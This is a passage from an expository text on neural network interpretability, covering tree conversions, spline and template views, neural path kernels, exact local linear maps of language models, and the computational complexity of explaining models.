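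In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) describe a faster conversion that also covers recurrent networks. They acknowledge that the resulting trees may be too complex to understand, and that image tasks may still be too large for the method. To get a readable result, they use the tree to calculate how important each input is.

We could also leave out every leaf that no real example reaches. If a network was trained on 50,000 images, those images can reach at most 50,000 leaves, however many the tree has. But if nearly every image has its own leaf, the tree becomes a list with about one formula per image.

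### Splines and templates

A spline is a function made of simple pieces. In *Mad Max*, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018) prove that a large class of networks are splines, including convolutional and residual networks. Each layer takes the largest of several linear formulas for each of its outputs. For a ReLU neuron, as *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) also explains, there are just two regions, one where the output is zero and one where it is the weighted sum. The whole network then has the form

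$$f(x) = A[x]\,x + B[x],$$

where the matrix $A[x]$ and the constants $B[x]$ are the same for all inputs in a region.

Balestriero and Baraniuk interpret this as template matching. In a classifier, each row of the combined matrix is a template for one class, and the class's score is the dot product of the template and the image, plus a constant. Engineers have long understood classifiers that compare a signal with fixed templates. If a network had a fixed template for "malignant", the clinic could display it as a picture and see which pixels raise the score.

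But the templates change from region to region. In the three-neuron network, the template at (0.6, 0.3) is (1, 1), with a constant of 0. At (0.9, 0.6), it is (−1, −1), with a constant of 2. Either template, taken as a description of the whole network, would be wrong for half of the cases.

The theory has been more useful for improving and comparing networks than for interpreting them. Balestriero and Baraniuk added a training penalty that pushes the templates for different classes towards being at right angles to each other, which significantly improved classification on CIFAR-10 and two other standard image datasets. They also measured the distance between two images by comparing which regions the images fall into. Researchers still use the theory to analyse networks, for example in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026).

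### Paths, gates and a kernel that is a product

The on-off patterns lead back to kernels. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, treat each ReLU neuron as a gate that is open (1) or closed (0). A path starts at one input, passes through one neuron in each hidden layer and ends at the output. In a fully connected network without constants, the output is a sum over all paths:

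$$f(x) = \sum_p x_{(p)}\, A_p(x)\, v_p.$$

Here $x_{(p)}$ is the input where path $p$ starts, $A_p(x)$ is 1 if every gate on the path is open and 0 otherwise, and $v_p$ is the product of the weights along the path. The formula separates the gates, which depend on the input, from the weights, which don't.

If we treat $x_{(p)} A_p(x)$ as the features, their dot product for two inputs is the neural path kernel. (It isn't Domingos's path kernel, whose path is the one the weights take during training.) Its value is

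$$K(x, x') = (x \cdot x') \prod_l \big(G_l(x) \cdot G_l(x')\big),$$

where $G_l(x)$ lists the gates in layer $l$, so each factor counts the neurons in that layer that are on for both inputs. Suppose that a network has two hidden layers and that two scans share one open gate in the first and two in the second. Each input pixel then has 1 × 2 = 2 paths that are open for both scans, and the kernel is twice the dot product of the scans.

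This form shows where in the network two inputs start to differ. Because the overlaps multiply, moderate differences in each layer can make the product small. If two inputs share 80% of their open gates in each of ten layers, the product is only 11% of what it would be for identical patterns. If they share none in some layer, the kernel is zero. The clinic could learn that its network treats two scans alike until the eighth layer and then separates them, but it would still have to find out what the neurons in that layer respond to.

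Lakshminarayanan and Singh also tested how much of what a network learns is in its gates, by freezing the gates at different stages of training and then training new weights from scratch. With gates from late in training, the retrained network did as well on new data as an ordinary network. With gates from early in training, it did worse than the fixed kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network. Like the frozen tangent kernels of Fort and colleagues, the gates became useful only through training.

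Lakshminarayanan, Singh and Rajkumar (2022), in *Explicitising the Implicit Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks via Duality*, used one network to set the gates and another to compute the output through them. They replaced the second network's input with the number 1 everywhere. They also shuffled the layers of gates, since the order of the factors in a product doesn't matter. On CIFAR-10, a VGG network had 93.6% accuracy when trained normally and 93.5% with both changes.

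Lakshminarayanan and colleagues conclude that researchers should not look for readable features in the second network. That seems right, since it performs just as well with its layers in an arbitrary order and without receiving the image. But the gating network still processes the image layer by layer, so understanding the model requires explaining why the gating network's neurons switch on.

The paper's solution is to make the gating network linear, so each gate depends directly on a weighted sum of the pixels. People could then view the weights behind each gate as a picture. The paper reports a better balance between accuracy and interpretability than conventional methods achieve. But this is a new design, so it doesn't explain a network the clinic already uses.

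### One linear map for one prompt

Most current language models use smooth nonlinear steps, so they have no sharply separated regions. In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) nevertheless writes a model's output for one particular text as an exact linear map, with one matrix for each token:

$$y = \sum_i J_i\, x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the list of numbers that represents token $i$ and $y$ is the one that represents the predicted next token. The revised version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, reports a relative error below $10^{-13}$, which is close to the rounding error of the computer.

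The method relies on writing each step as an input-dependent factor times the input. For example, one common nonlinear step is $x \cdot \sigma(x)$, where $\sigma(x)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that grows with $x$. At $x = 2$, $\sigma(x)$ is 0.88. If we freeze it at that value, the step becomes multiplication by 0.88, which gives exactly the right output, 1.76. Golden also freezes the corresponding factors in the attention and normalisation steps, then multiplies out the rest.

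The resulting matrices are simple. Each can stretch its input in several directions, but one usually dominates. Golden measures this with a "stable rank", which is 1 when a matrix stretches its input in only one direction. Over 100 short phrases, the stable rank for the first token averaged 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B.

The main directions also correspond to recognisable words. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The directions on the output side of its matrices decode to "most" and "first", and those on the input side decode to words such as "bridge" and "Marin". In Qwen 3 14B, the early layers decode to nonsense, but words about bridges, roads and coasts become clear by about layer 25.

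Golden took the matrices for the phrase "The Golden Gate" from a middle layer and applied them to other texts. Given "Here is a painting of the", Qwen 3 8B then wrote about the Golden Gate Bridge. This is some evidence that the matrices contain the concept, although the test had only three examples.

Exactness alone means very little. For any non-zero input and any output, some matrix turns the input into the output, and we can always choose one with a single stretching direction. The matrices discussed here are interesting because they come from the model's own steps.

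The matrices also don't show how the output would change if the input changed. For example, increasing $x$ from −2 to −1.9 lowers the output of the nonlinear step from −0.238 to −0.247. The frozen factor at $x = -2$ is +0.12, which would raise the output if it stayed fixed, but the factor changes with $x$. Golden calls the map "pointwise" linear because it is valid only at the input used to compute it. A short distance away, the matrices will be very different. Computing them takes about 20 seconds for an eight-token text with Qwen 3 14B.

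### How hard it is to answer questions about a model

All these rewritings depend on the assumption that some types of model are easier to understand than others. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) made this assumption precise by asking how long a computer needs to answer questions about a model's predictions. They studied only models whose inputs and outputs are all yes-or-no.

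Suppose a model uses 20 yes-or-no findings to decide whether to recommend a biopsy. A patient might ask how few findings would have to change to change the recommendation. A doctor might ask for the smallest set of findings that determines the recommendation regardless of the others, or ask whether a particular set is enough to determine it. A hospital planner who knows some of the findings might ask how many combinations of the rest would lead the model to recommend a biopsy.

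| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient set | NP-complete | Polynomial | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Checking a sufficient set | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Counting combinations | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial" means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For the other entries, every known method takes exponentially long in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe no method can avoid this. They also believe that $\Sigma_2^p$-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

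The table mostly supports the common view. Every question is easier to answer for trees than for networks, and all but the last are easier for linear models than for networks. Even for the last question, a computer can quickly approximate the count for a linear model but, under standard assumptions, not for a network. Barceló and colleagues also found evidence that depth matters. Under a further assumption, and with a limit on the number of digits in each weight, finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six.

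But the ranking in the table depends on the question. Finding the smallest sufficient set is easier for linear models than for trees, while counting is easier for trees. Finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-complete even for a tree, so being able to follow every branch doesn't guarantee a quick answer to every reasonable question. Barceló and colleagues add that worst cases may not reflect practice, and that they don't claim to have captured what people mean by "interpretable".

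A sufficient set has to determine the output for every combination of the other inputs, including combinations that no patient could have or, in a model that used pixels, images of pure noise. A later paper, *Hard to Explain* (2024), instead studies explanations that only have to hold for realistic inputs. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) applies complexity theory to a different type of model, which adds up a separate contribution from each input.

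*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) examines models that combine several simpler ones. Such a model may be hard to understand even if each of its parts is readable. Suppose a model recommends a biopsy only if a patient meets every condition on a long list, where each condition involves three findings, such as "fever, or no rash, or a visible lump". Each condition can be checked by its own small tree with three questions. But finding out whether any patient could get a biopsy requires solving the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

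### When the tree is exponentially large

Converting a network into a tree and analyzing the tree instead doesn't generally get round these results, because "polynomial" means polynomial in the size of the tree, which can grow exponentially with the size of the network. A network with 50 hidden neurons can have a tree with $2^{50}$ leaves. A computer that checked a billion leaves per second would need 13 days to go through them once, and 40 trillion years to go through the $2^{100}$ leaves possible with 100 neurons.

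People face the same problem with much smaller models. The rule "recommend a biopsy if at least 11 of the 20 findings are present" is a linear model that anyone can apply by counting. The same rule written as a decision tree with one finding per question has 352,716 leaves, even if each branch stops as soon as the answer is certain. Each question is clear, but a reader of the tree would struggle to discover that the rule is just a count.

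If we let branches merge when their counts of "yes" and "no" answers so far match, 110 questions are enough. The Barceló results for trees also cover these diagrams. An ordinary tree is so large because it can't reuse the result of a calculation in different branches, while a network can. If a network works by something like counting, converting it into a tree can hide the counting that would have explained it.

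### When one piece is enough

Defenders of these exact forms can reply that nobody has to read the whole tree. A patient wants to understand one result, and for that patient's input a ReLU network is a single linear formula. The path to the leaf also shows exactly where the formula stops being valid.

In the three-neuron network, for example, the input (0.6, 0.3) gives an output of 0.9, and the formula there is $x_1 + x_2$. Increasing $x_1$ raises the output by the same amount, as long as $x_1$ stays at or below 0.7. Without that limit, the explanation would be misleading, because at $x_1 = 1$ the formula gives 1.3 but the network's output is 0.7.

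Exact importance scores have an advantage over explanations that only estimate how a model behaves near an input. Monke and colleagues compared their exact scores with those of popular methods such as LIME and SHAP, which probe a model from outside. The methods disagreed, more so in complex cases, and only the exact scores matched the right answer where it was known. But they acknowledge that "importance" can mean different things, so a comparison may favour whichever meaning its designers prefer.

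Local formulas are most useful when each input is something with a name, such as a gene. Arcadia Science (2025), a biology company, argues for using exact linear maps to study networks that are nonlinear overall. It has applied them to models of gene expression and of how genes affect an organism's traits. A biologist can look up the genes with the largest weights in one prediction and check whether they also matter in others.

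For a scan, the formula has one weight per pixel, and a network with a million hidden neurons has up to a million boundaries that a small change to the scan might cross. Such formulas can be more informative when combined. The average gradient outer product, which drew attention to the eyes in the lipstick classifier, combines them, since the gradient within each region is the list of weights in the local formula.

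A local formula is also little help if the clinic buys a new scanner. The scanner could change every pixel slightly, which could move most scans into regions with different formulas, and the old formulas don't show what the new ones will be.
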